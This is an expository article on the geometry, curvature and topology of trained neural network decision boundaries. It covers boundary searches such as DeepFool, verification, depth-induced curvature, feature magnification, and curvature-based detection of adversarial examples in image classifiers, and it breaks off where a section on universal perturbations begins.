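# The decision boundaries of trained neural networks: their geometry, curvature and topology

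## What a decision boundary is and how its shape is measured

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible inputs where the label changes. For a neural network that classifies images, each point in that space is a complete image. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point with 3,072 coordinates. Most points in this space look like static to a person, but the network assigns a label to every one.

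Two networks with the same decision boundary and the same labels on either side of it classify every input identically, even if their weights differ. Test accuracy is measured at a few thousand points, and the shape of the boundary describes how the network classifies all other inputs.

A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and returns the label with the highest logit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write the logits for C labels as f_1(x), …, f_C(x) in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Many networks then turn the logits into probabilities, but this keeps their order, so it does not move the boundary. The decision region of label i is the set of inputs on which f_i is the highest logit.

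To study the border between two labels i and j, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, subtract one logit from the other:

F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x).

F is positive where i outscores j, negative where j outscores i, and zero where they tie. The pairwise boundary is the set of points where F(x) = 0. It has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it is a curve in a plane, a surface in three-dimensional space, and a 3,071-dimensional surface for CIFAR-10. F depends only on the scores of i and j. "Cat" and "dog" can tie at a point where "horse" outscores both, and the predicted label does not change there. The decision boundary consists only of the parts of the pairwise boundaries where the two tied labels have the highest score, which is how *Not So Robust After All* (2023) defines it.

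The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the coordinates plus a constant. Then F(x) = w·x + b for some list of weights w and constant b, and the pairwise boundary is a flat sheet (a hyperplane). Each decision region has flat faces and no dents, and may extend to infinity. The distance from an input to the sheet is |F(x)| / |w|. A neural network has no such formula, so its boundary has to be searched for.

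### Finding a point on the boundary

Bisection is the easier of the two common searches. It starts from two inputs with different labels and checks the label at the midpoint. If the midpoint has the first input's label, it replaces the first input; otherwise it replaces the second. The two ends always have different labels, so the boundary must cross the line between them, and twenty halvings narrow the gap about a millionfold. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, ran a search of this kind along random directions from each test image. A straight line can cross the boundary many times, and bisection finds only one crossing, not necessarily the first. The 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues shows a line between two images with the same label that passes through four other regions.

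Bisection also needs a direction, and the direction to the nearest point on the boundary isn't known in advance. A search can use the gradient of F, written ∇F, which lists how fast F changes with each coordinate and points the way F rises fastest. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is a well-known search of this kind. At the current image, it replaces the network with the linear classifier that matches the network's logits and gradients there. It computes the exact distance to each of the linear classifier's flat boundaries, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. A final stretch of 2% carries the image across the network's boundary. If the original classifier is linear, one step finds the smallest change. On a network the method is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

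Every such search therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If it finds an input with another label at distance 0.3, the boundary is at most 0.3 away, because the straight line to that input has to cross it. There may be a nearer crossing that the search missed, so the bound can be much too large. On GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, DeepFool needed to alter images by an average of 0.19% of their length as vectors of pixel values to change the label. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of one size for all images, needed 4.7%, so its estimate of the distance was about 25 times as large.

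The usual remedy is to run several searches and keep the shortest distance for each input. Scionis and colleagues do this with a pool of search methods, because no single method is best on every network and every image. They score each method by how close its distances come to the shortest ones found by the pool, so a perfect score doesn't show how close the method comes to the true shortest distances.

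Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured how much quick searches overestimate the distance to the decision boundary in small networks. They compared a pool of seven such searches with an exact solver on about 2,250 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They defined distance as the largest change to any single pixel value. The pool's distances were on average 4.09% too long on MNIST and 2.21% too long on CIFAR-10. This is reassuring, but the networks had only between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained ones got only about half of the CIFAR-10 images right. The comparison took some 45,000 processor-core hours, and the solver still failed to reach a proven optimum on 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones, which Marro and Lombardi left out. If the quick searches also do worse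 on these hard examples, the averages understate their error. Marro and Lombardi also prove that deciding whether a label change exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from the function max(0, x), known as ReLU. In the worst case, the running time of every known method for deciding this grows extremely fast with the size of the network.

Verification proves lower bounds on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. A verifier starts with a ball around the input and computes, layer by layer, a simple shape that encloses everything the network could turn that ball into. If the original label still has the highest score everywhere in the enclosing shape, no boundary passes through the ball. A loose enclosure weakens the bound, and even a box drawn around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. Chiu, Zhang and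 colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, use tilted shapes that fit more closely, and improved the verified accuracy of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. They still describe tight verification at scale as an open challenge for Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes to all coordinates). Most geometric studies use Euclidean distance too, so the distances they report are mostly upper bounds with no useful lower bound for comparison.

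This matters most when comparing two networks. If one network's boundary seems to lie twice as far away as the other's, that network may be better, or the search may have done badly on it. The distances alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Normal, tangent and curvature

At a boundary point z, the gradient ∇F(z) is perpendicular to the boundary. F stays at zero along the boundary, so its rate of change in those directions is zero, and the directions with zero rate of change are exactly those perpendicular to the gradient. The line along ∇F(z) is the normal. The directions perpendicular to it are the tangent directions, which together form the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the boundary at z. Because F is f_i minus f_j, the gradient points into the region of label i.

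Curvature measures how quickly the boundary leaves its tangent plane. Choose a tangent direction v and cut the boundary with the two-dimensional plane that contains both v and the normal. The cut is an ordinary curve. One circle fits this curve best at z, and the curvature is one divided by that circle's radius, with a sign. A flat boundary corresponds to an infinitely large circle and has curvature zero. The formula is

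κ = vᵀHv / (|v|² |∇F|),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The quantity vᵀHv records how F bends along v. Dividing by |v|² makes the length chosen for v irrelevant, and dividing by |∇F| does the same for the scale of the logits: if every logit grows tenfold, H and ∇F both grow tenfold, and neither the boundary nor κ changes.

The formula follows from expanding F to second order around z. Moving a small distance t from z along a unit tangent vector v does not change F to first order, but changes it by ½t²vᵀHv to second order. Returning to the boundary requires a correction along the normal, where each unit of movement changes F by |∇F|. The boundary therefore lies at a signed height of −½κt² from the tangent plane, with the direction towards region i counted as positive.

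A classifier on the plane with two labels shows the signs. Give label i the constant logit 4 and label j the logit x² + y². Then

F = 4 − x² − y²,

and the region of label i is a disc of radius 2. At the boundary point (2, 0) the gradient is (−4, 0), which has length 4 and points to the centre of the disc. H is −2I, meaning −2 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. With the tangent direction v = (0, 1), vᵀHv = −2, so κ = −2/4 = −1/2. The size is one over the radius, as it should be. The height formula also checks out: at t = 0.2 it gives 0.01, and the true circle has moved inwards by 0.01003.

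Negative curvature therefore means that the region of label i is locally convex, like the disc, and positive curvature means that the neighbouring region bulges into it. Seen from label j's side, the same circle has curvature +1/2 because F changes sign. The choice of side therefore has to stay fixed, and from here on i is always the label of the input from whose side we view the boundary. The main text of Paiton and colleagues uses the same convention, with positive curvature for a boundary that bows in towards the input, but the derivation in their appendix has an extra minus sign that reverses it.

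In more than two dimensions, a surface can bend differently in different directions. A riding saddle curves up from front to back and down from side to side. The principal curvatures are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular tangent directions, which includes the directions in which the surface bends most and least. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at every point. A direction is called flat if its curvature is close to zero. The mean curvature, which is the average of the principal curvatures, can be misleading because it is zero on a symmetric saddle even though the surface is far from flat.

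To compute the principal curvatures, one takes the eigenvalues of the matrix PHP / |∇F|, where P is a projection that removes any component along the normal. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose line it leaves unchanged.) If n is the gradient scaled to length one, P = I − nnᵀ. The 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues prints this projection with the unscaled gradient, which is correct only if the gradient has length one. Paiton and colleagues tested both versions on spheres, whose curvatures are known, and reported that both fail. The unscaled version's errors are often enormous. The scaled version's errors are small, and on a sphere of radius r in D dimensions they all equal 1/(Dr). This is exactly the error in the average curvature that results from counting the normal direction's zero eigenvalue as a curvature, so the scaled formula is correct when that zero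 is excluded. Paiton and colleagues also allow that the earlier measurements may have been correct for the cases they covered.

All of this requires F to be smooth enough to have second derivatives. F is not smooth in ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at creases.

### What the nearest boundary point can look like

Researchers often measure curvature at the boundary point nearest to an input. The straight line from the input to this point meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise moving the point slightly along the boundary would shorten the line. This can fail if the boundary has a crease there or if the limits on pixel values restrict how the input can change. The curvature at the nearest point also has a lower bound.

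Let r be the distance from the input to its nearest boundary point z. The ball of radius r around the input has no boundary inside it, so all of it belongs to region i. The boundary touches this ball at z and may not enter it. A small distance t from z, the surface of the ball has risen above the tangent plane by t²/(2r), on the side of the input. The boundary, at height −½κt², may rise no higher. Hence

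κ ≥ −1/r.

Where the boundary touches the ball of radius r around the input, it can curve around the input no more tightly than the ball's surface does. It can curve away from the input arbitrarily sharply, since even a needle-thin tip pointing at the input can touch the ball without entering it.

In the disc example, the nearest boundary point to an input at (1, 0) is (2, 0), so r = 1 and the limit is −1. The actual curvature, −1/2, is above this limit. For an input at the centre, r = 2 and the limit is −1/2, which equals the curvature. For an input at (−0.5, 0), the point (2, 0) is 2.5 away. If it were the nearest point, the limit would be −0.4, but the curvature of −1/2 is below that. The nearest point is in fact (−2, 0), at a distance of 1.5. So if a search returns a point where the curvature is below −1/r, some other boundary point must be nearer and the search has failed. A search can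 also fail when the curvature is above −1/r, so passing this test does not confirm that the point is the nearest. When r is as small as 0.1, the limit is −10, and the boundary can wrap sharply around the input without violating it. Paiton and colleagues state the same limit for positive curvature, which matches the sign convention in their appendix but not the one in their main text.

Balls that touch the boundary can also describe a whole boundary with one number. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers, at each boundary point, the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and stays inside its region. It defines global curvature as one over the radius of the smallest of these balls across the whole boundary. Global curvature can be large even where κ is zero. For example, two parallel flat walls two units apart have no curvature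 in the ordinary sense, but the largest ball that fits between them has radius one, so their global curvature is one.

They used this number to relate the nearest distance to the distance in a random direction. If the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance r, then it is r / cos θ away along a direction at angle θ to the normal. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal, with cos θ typically about 1/√d. The boundary is therefore about √d times farther away in a random direction than in the nearest one, or roughly 55 times for CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this scaling holds with high probability, up to constant factors, even for curved boundaries if the global curvature is small enough.

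### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

That factor of √d helps explain why a network can withstand random noise but fail on a much smaller deliberate change. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change the classifier's label. In one from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a change that is hard to see switches the network's label for a photograph from "whale" to "turtle". An adversarial example lies just across the boundary from a real input, and the gradient searches described above are attacks that produce such points. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps its correct labels under small deliberate changes.

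The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training image, a search looks for the change within a small ball of radius ε that most increases the network's error. The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image with its correct label. Marro and Lombardi write this as a nested problem of choosing weights that minimise the maximum error over the ball. Paiton and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially at ε = 0.5. By their estimate from 100 test images, accuracy under changes of length 0.5 was 0% for the first and about 65% for the second. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained network was less accurate, at 91% against 95%. Like any other boundary search, the inner search can miss the worst change, so the method has no formal guarantee, as *Veriphi* (2026) notes.

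### Slices, projections and the shape of a region

A surface in 3,072 dimensions can't be drawn directly, and the two ways of making a flat picture of it preserve different things. A slice shows the plane through an input x spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, with each point (a, b) coloured by the label the network gives to x + au + bv. It preserves the network's label for every input it shows, and the distance between two points on the page, √(Δa² + Δb²), equals the distance between the two inputs.

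A projection takes many inputs from across the space and plots them all on the page. t-SNE, a popular projection method, tends to keep close neighbours close, but distances on the page have no fixed relation to distances in the original space. Paiton and colleagues list three problems with using such a picture as a map of the boundary: different inputs can land on the same spot, distances are distorted, and a spot on the page can't be traced back to a single input. A line drawn between two clusters in a t-SNE plot therefore has no definite location in input space.

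A slice exaggerates the boundary's curvature if its plane meets the boundary at a slant, just as a cut near the end of an orange has a more tightly curved rim than the orange itself. Only a plane that contains the normal to the boundary shows the true curvature. A slice can also make a connected region look disconnected. Cutting a ring doughnut in half from top to bottom exposes two separate discs, although the doughnut is in one piece.

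Whether a region is in one piece is a question of topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. A region is path-connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path, straight or winding, that stays inside it. A doughnut and a banana are path-connected, but an archipelago is not, because any path between two islands crosses the sea. A region is convex if the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. This is a much stronger condition, which the banana does not meet.

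A path-connected region is simply connected if every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A solid banana is simply connected. A doughnut is not, because a loop that runs once around the ring would have to leave the dough and cross the hole to shrink to a point. The rubber wall of a hollow ball is simply connected even though it encloses a cavity, because any loop in the wall can slide around to one side and close up. So a simply connected region has no hole like the doughnut's, but it can still completely surround a pocket of another label.

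## How depth bends the boundary of a random network, and what training changes

Before training, a network's weights are random, but it already assigns a label to every input and so has a decision boundary. The shape of that boundary reflects only the architecture, not any data. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found that some of the boundary's principal curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers if the random weights are large enough.

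### Order and chaos

Each layer of their networks takes the list x of the previous layer's outputs, computes

h = Wx + b,

and passes on φ(h). Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and φ is a smooth function that acts on each number separately. The simulations use φ = tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer, and each bias from one with variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the total input to a neuron at about the same size however wide the layers are.

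In very wide layers the random fluctuations average out, so a few formulas describe what almost every such network does. One formula tracks q, the average of the squared entries of h. From one layer to the next,

q_new = σ_w² E[φ(√q_old · z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. For tanh, q usually settles within about four layers at a value q* that depends only on the two variances.

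Two inputs that differ slightly behave in a more interesting way. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* · z)²].

If χ₁ is below 1, small differences shrink at every layer, and even inputs that start far apart end up with nearly the same output. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. If χ₁ is above 1, small differences grow, which is the chaotic phase. The growth eventually stops because tanh is bounded. After about twenty layers, the correlation between the two signals settles at a fixed value below 1. With large enough weights that value is zero, so even two nearly identical inputs produce uncorrelated signals in the last layers.

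For σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0.3, the defaults in the simulations, the formula gives χ₁ ≈ 2.4. Each layer multiplies a small distance by √χ₁, about 1.54, so ten layers stretch it about 74-fold.

### How a flat boundary becomes curved

Poole and colleagues have an exact recursion, in the limit of wide layers, for a curve that travels forwards through the network. They start with a circle of inputs. Let g be the squared length of the curve's image per unit of angle, and k its curvature, both rescaled so that they don't depend on the width. Then

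g_new = χ₁ g_old,

k²_new = k²_old / χ₁ + 3χ₂ / χ₁²,

where χ₂ = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* · z)²]. Stretching flattens a curve, just as a balloon's surface gets flatter as it inflates, so the old curvature fades by a factor of √χ₁ per layer. The last term is fresh bending, which comes from the curvature of φ itself and would vanish if φ were a straight line.

In the chaotic phase, the fading of earlier bends and the addition of new ones balance when k² = 3χ₂ / (χ₁(χ₁ − 1)). With the default settings, k rises from 0.28 to about 1.3 within a few layers and stays there, while the curve keeps getting 1.54 times longer per layer. Because the curve gets exponentially longer without getting straighter, the number of turns it makes also grows exponentially. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer closely followed these formulas.

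The decision boundary has to be traced in the opposite direction. A linear classifier reads the last layer, so in the space of last-layer outputs the boundary is a flat sheet. In input space it is the set of inputs that the network sends to that sheet. The chain rule gives its curvature one layer further back. Let T be the function that one layer computes, with first derivatives J, and let F be the function that is zero on the boundary after that layer, with second derivatives H. Before the layer, the boundary is where F(T(x)) = 0, and its curvature along a tangent direction v is

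κ = [(Jv)ᵀH(Jv) + vᵀBv] / (|v|² |Jᵀ∇F|),

where B collects the second derivatives of T, weighted by the entries of ∇F.

If the boundary is flat after the layer, H is zero but B generally isn't, so the boundary is curved before the layer. At the next layer back, this curvature enters through H. On average, |Jv|² is χ₁|v|² and |Jᵀ∇F| is √χ₁ |∇F|, so the inherited curvature is multiplied by about χ₁/√χ₁ = √χ₁ per layer. In the chaotic phase, √χ₁ is above 1 and the inherited curvature grows exponentially with the number of layers, because going backwards undoes each layer's stretching and a circle becomes more tightly curved as it shrinks. In the ordered phase, √χ₁ is below 1 and the inherited curvature fades.

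This argument is rough, because it uses the average stretch for every direction. Poole and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature numerically and gave no formula for it. They took random starting points, moved each one by gradient descent until it lay on the boundary, and computed the principal curvatures there. They repeated this at each layer. The four largest and four most negative curvatures, averaged over points in one network, all grew exponentially in magnitude from the output back to the input.

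With 1,000 coordinates, though, the boundary has 999 principal curvatures, and the paper claims exponential growth for only "a subset" of them. A random network stretches some directions much more than others, and the boundary gains little curvature in directions that the later layers barely stretch. So the boundary may be sharply bent in some directions and almost flat in many others.

The forward result requires depth. Poole and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer and a bounded, non-decreasing φ, the rescaled length of the circle's image grows at most like the square root of the width, for any weights. In a chaotic deep network, this length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

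These results concern what a deep network can express. Training might never find such a boundary, and there would often be little reason to want one, since it could separate almost identical inputs. The boundaries of trained image classifiers are flat in most directions. The points measured in the random networks are also arbitrary places in input space, with no photographs nearby. Poole and colleagues suggest using random networks as a null model, a baseline for identifying what is special about trained ones.

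The effect of depth also depends on the activation function φ. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its average squared slope is 1/2. He scaling, a common way to choose starting weights for ReLU networks, sets σ_w² = 2, which gives χ₁ = 1, exactly on the border between the two phases. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, calculated how many kinks the output of a wide random ReLU network has along a straight line through input space. To leading order, each neuron contributes less than one kink on average, for any weight variance. Adding layers therefore adds bends only in proportion to the number of neurons, so the exponential growth found with tanh doesn't carry over to this count.

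### The metric that features induce

To see what training does to this geometry, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, looked at how a network's hidden layers stretch the space around each input. The outputs of a hidden layer are the network's features. If J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input, a small step v in input space moves the features by Jv, which has squared length

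|Jv|² = vᵀgv, with g = JᵀJ.

The matrix g is the metric that the hidden layer's features induce on input space. It gives the length in feature space of any small step in the input, and it generally varies from point to point.

The magnification at a point, √det g, is the factor by which the features enlarge a tiny volume there. It equals the product of the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. If a network with two inputs stretches one direction threefold and halves the other, a tiny square becomes a rectangle with 1.5 times the area. A layer with fewer features than the input has coordinates must collapse some directions, which would make the product zero, so Zavatone-Veth and colleagues multiply only the non-zero factors in that case.

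In an infinitely wide random network with one hidden layer and smooth φ, they found that the metric has the form

g = e^Ω (I + 2Ω′ x xᵀ),

where Ω depends only on |x|² and Ω′ is its derivative. The magnification is then the same at all inputs of equal length, whatever they depict. Wide deep random networks have the same symmetry. So before training, a wide network doesn't magnify the border between cats and dogs any more than other places at the same distance from the origin.

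Training breaks this symmetry. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained small networks to separate 400 points in a square along a wavy line, and computed the magnification on a grid of 1,600 points during training. At first its peaks had no clear relation to the task, but by the end it was highest near the boundary, especially around the crests of the wave. The ridge of high magnification was blurred in networks with 5 hidden neurons and followed the boundary closely in those with 250.

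For images, they had to rely on slices. They blended two test images pixel by pixel and computed the magnification at each blend. In a network with 2,000 hidden neurons trained on MNIST digits, the magnification developed a peak in the middle of the path, near the point where the label changed. ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network that reached 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, showed the same pattern, and the difference in magnification between the boundary and the original images was greatest in the last layers. Ridges of high magnification also appeared at boundaries where the network was wrong, but not in slices between three correctly classified images of one class. This suggests that the magnification follows the network's own boundary wherever it lies.

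A half-and-half blend of a horse and a frog isn't a realistic photograph, and a few slices cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional space. In a check that didn't use blends, artificially generated, ambiguous digits had higher magnification on average than clean test digits. The pattern also depends on the training method. It appeared in a network that learned its features without labels using Barlow Twins, where a simple classifier trained on those features supplied the boundary. There was no clear pattern with SimCLR, another label-free method. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that SimCLR's rescaling of the features makes ordinary distance the wrong measure there. They leave open whether magnification improves generalisation, and note that too much could make a network oversensitive to small changes.

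### The same boundary with and without magnification

A network can also have a good boundary without magnifying the space around it. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove this for two equally common classes whose inputs form round, normally distributed clouds of the same size. The best boundary is the flat sheet halfway between the two centres. At signed distance r from this sheet, the true probability of the second class is 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), where α increases as the clouds get tighter or further apart. This probability changes fastest at r = 0, so a network that outputs the correct probabilities is always most sensitive at the boundary.

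The logit is the value computed just before the probability. Whether it is most sensitive at the boundary depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the ideal logit is αr, which has the same slope everywhere. With squared error and targets of −1 and 1, the ideal output is tanh(αr/2), whose slope peaks at the boundary. Both functions change sign at r = 0, so they give the same boundary. With three or more classes, even the probabilities can be less sensitive on the boundary than just beside it.

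Panahi and colleagues measure the largest stretch factor, whereas Zavatone-Veth and colleagues multiply all the non-zero ones. Panahi and colleagues also assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the ideal answer. For hidden layers, they prove only that sensitivity concentrates at the boundary under certain conditions. Their result is therefore compatible with the ridges in trained image networks, but it shows that good classification doesn't require such a ridge. It also doesn't establish whether the boundary is flat or curved.

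### What training does to curvature

In the original workshop paper, *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations*, Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan (2022) reported that training magnifies areas along the boundary and reduces curvature there. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues withdrew the numbers behind the curvature claim, calling them "unreliable". Their software had used automatic differentiation, and numerical errors made it consistently overestimate the curvature. With an explicit formula, the curvature still changes during training and shows some structure related to the task, but the pattern is harder to interpret. The magnification result still held after the correction, and the abstract of the latest version, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026), *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network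 representations?*, claims only magnification.

The 2022 result concerned the Ricci scalar, which describes how volumes in the induced metric differ from those in flat space. This is a property of the whole space around a point, whereas κ describes how one surface inside that space bends, so the result wouldn't have shown that the boundary gets flatter even if it had held up. For example, in a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the features only give the points of the plane new coordinates, so the Ricci scalar is zero everywhere. The boundary is a straight line in those coordinates but can still be a curve in the original plane.

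Özkan and Hirsch measured where networks bend before and after training. They trained ReLU networks on a small set of breast-tumour measurements and counted how often hidden neurons switched on or off along straight lines between cases not used in training. Their formula for random networks predicted the counts accurately before training. After training, there were fewer switches between cases with the same diagnosis and more between cases with different diagnoses. Training had moved the bending towards the gaps between classes, where the boundary has to lie.

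However, a switch marks a change in the slope of some hidden neuron's output, and it may occur far from the decision boundary. Even a switch on the boundary doesn't necessarily bend it. For example, in the plane, the function that equals x for negative x and 2x for positive x changes slope at x = 0, but its zero set is still the straight line x = 0.

Finding how curved a trained boundary is requires measuring κ on the boundary itself. Paiton and colleagues did this and found that curvature depends much more on the training method than on the architecture or test accuracy. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter near the images in the data set.

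## Image classifiers whose boundaries are flat in most directions and curved in a few

In their 2017 paper, Fawzi and colleagues computed all the principal curvatures of the CIFAR-10 boundaries of LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), two small networks whose layers apply the same filters at every position in the image. They measured the curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 validation images, which were kept out of training, and averaged the results.

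Nearly all of the averaged curvatures were close to zero. Among the few that were not, the negative ones outweighed the positive ones. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), reports the same imbalance for other networks and for ImageNet.

The boundaries may be flat in most directions even without training. Random deep networks also have only a subset of sharply curved directions, and neither version of the paper compares its trained networks with untrained ones. Which directions are curved, and whether they are the same for different images, is better evidence of learning.

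Networks like these normally use ReLU, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore usually estimate curvature by comparing gradients a short step apart, which measures how much the boundary bends over that step.

### Which way the boundary bends

The sign of the imbalance depends on the order in which the logits are subtracted, which differs between these papers. In the convention used so far, the boundary wraps around the image where the curvature is negative, and the neighbouring region bulges towards the image where the curvature is positive. When Fawzi and colleagues use curvature to detect altered images, they subtract the image's own logit from the other label's, which swaps the two signs. Their negative average therefore means that the neighbouring region bulges towards the image.

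This reading would explain two oddities. The text of the 2017 paper gives natural images a negative mean curvature, but its results table gives a positive one, which would be correct if the table subtracts the logits in the original order. Paiton and colleagues also report negative mean curvature near images in ordinarily trained networks, and the limit they state for curvature at the nearest boundary point is correct only if negative means bulging towards the image. Still, the evidence for the imbalance is stronger than the evidence for its direction.

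### Directions that many images share

To find out whether different images have the same curved directions, Fawzi and colleagues computed the most curved principal directions near each of 100 training images. They put these directions into one matrix and computed its leading singular vectors, u₁, u₂ and so on. The vector u₁ is the direction that overlaps most with the whole collection, and each later vector is the direction with the most overlap among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

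They then went to 1,000 boundary points near validation images and compared the curvature along each uᵢ with the curvature along random directions:

ρᵢ = |uᵢᵀPHPuᵢ| / (average of |vᵀPHPv| over random unit vectors v).

For LeNet, the average ρᵢ was well above 1 for the first directions. If every image had its own curved directions, the boundary would curve no more along the directions found from the training images than along random ones, and ρᵢ would be about 1. A hundred images were therefore enough to find directions in which the boundary is unusually curved near images in general.

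Displayed as pictures, the first of these directions are small patches of light and dark stripes. They resemble Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one place and one angle. Fawzi and colleagues say only that the network learned to curve its boundary along them, but the chain rule suggests a reason. If the first layer computes Wx + b and the rest of the network computes G from that, then F(x) = G(Wx + b) and

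vᵀHv = (Wv)ᵀH_G(Wv),

where H_G holds the second derivatives of G. A pattern v that no first-layer filter responds to has Wv = 0, so F doesn't bend along it at all. A pattern that the filters respond to strongly can bend F a great deal. Image networks usually learn edge filters in their first layer, which makes small edges likely candidates for the most curved directions.

The first 200 shared directions span a subspace S. Fawzi and colleagues projected several kinds of image change onto S and divided the length of the projection by the length of the whole change:

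| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Small shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The value for random noise is the one expected by chance, since √(200/3072) is about 0.255. The squares of these numbers are easier to interpret, because squared lengths in perpendicular directions add up. S has 6.5% of the dimensions but contains about 41% of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation for LeNet and 36% for NiN. The perturbations are therefore strongly concentrated in S, though more than half of their squared length lies outside it.

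The difference between two images has only about 1% of its squared length in S. This agrees with the paper's finding that a straight line between two images with the same label usually stays in their region. But the low number may be due more to the photographs than to the network, because photographs differ mostly in broad areas of light and colour, and almost any collection of fine stripes would capture little of that difference. Fawzi and colleagues also take the third row as a sign that the network has learned to ignore small shifts, but shifts lie in S almost as much as random noise does, since 0.22 and 0.24 are barely below the value for noise.

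A more direct test was to add noise to the images. Noise inside S changed LeNet's label far more often than equally large noise perpendicular to S.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that S is part of what the network uses to recognise objects. For each class, they moved images of other classes to the border with that class and averaged the second-derivative matrices of the logit difference there. The eigenvectors of this average gave a ranking of directions from most to least curved. They then kept only the images' components along a chosen set of directions and measured how well the network still classified the images.

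In many cases a fairly small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Large movements along flat directions left the logits almost unchanged. So the 1% of the difference between two images that lies in S may contain much of what the network uses to tell them apart. Jetley and colleagues conclude that the network is easy to fool along the curved directions because it uses them to classify images.

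### Detecting adversarial examples by curvature

DeepFool moves an image just across the decision boundary, and every principal curvature has the opposite sign when viewed from that side. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether the sign of the mean curvature could distinguish altered images from originals. With LeNet, the sign was as expected for 97% of original images and 96% of altered ones. With NiN, the figures were 94% and 93%.

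ImageNet pictures have too many coordinates to compute every principal curvature, so the detector for larger networks estimates the mean curvature from a sample of random directions. It uses the derivatives at the image itself, assuming the boundary is close by, and averages over the borders with all the other labels. If the result is above a threshold, the detector classifies the image as altered and gives the label with the most strongly curved border as its guess for the original.

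The method needed no training on adversarial examples, and with the best threshold it was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet against DeepFool perturbations. It recovered the original label of 92% of altered images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19 when the threshold was set to zero.

DeepFool is close to the easiest attack for this detector to catch because it stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times larger, detection got worse. The curvature at the altered image is then less informative about the part of the boundary that the image crossed. An attacker who knew about the detector could use larger perturbations, or search for a misclassified image where the curvature resembles that at an unaltered image. Attacks designed around a particular defence have broken most published defences against adversarial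 examples, and the 2017 paper doesn't test its detector against one.

A later paper, *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019), describes a detector that flags an image if its "curvature" score exceeds a threshold. On 1,000 MNIST digits, an attack spread the scores out towards larger values. But the paper notes that it uses "curvature" loosely. The score measures how strongly the network's output probabilities depend on its weights, so the detector's success is not evidence about the shape of the decision boundary.

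### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that alters the label of most images it is added to. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017, published in 2018 as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues explain why such changes can be small. They begin with a flat boundary and then add curvature.

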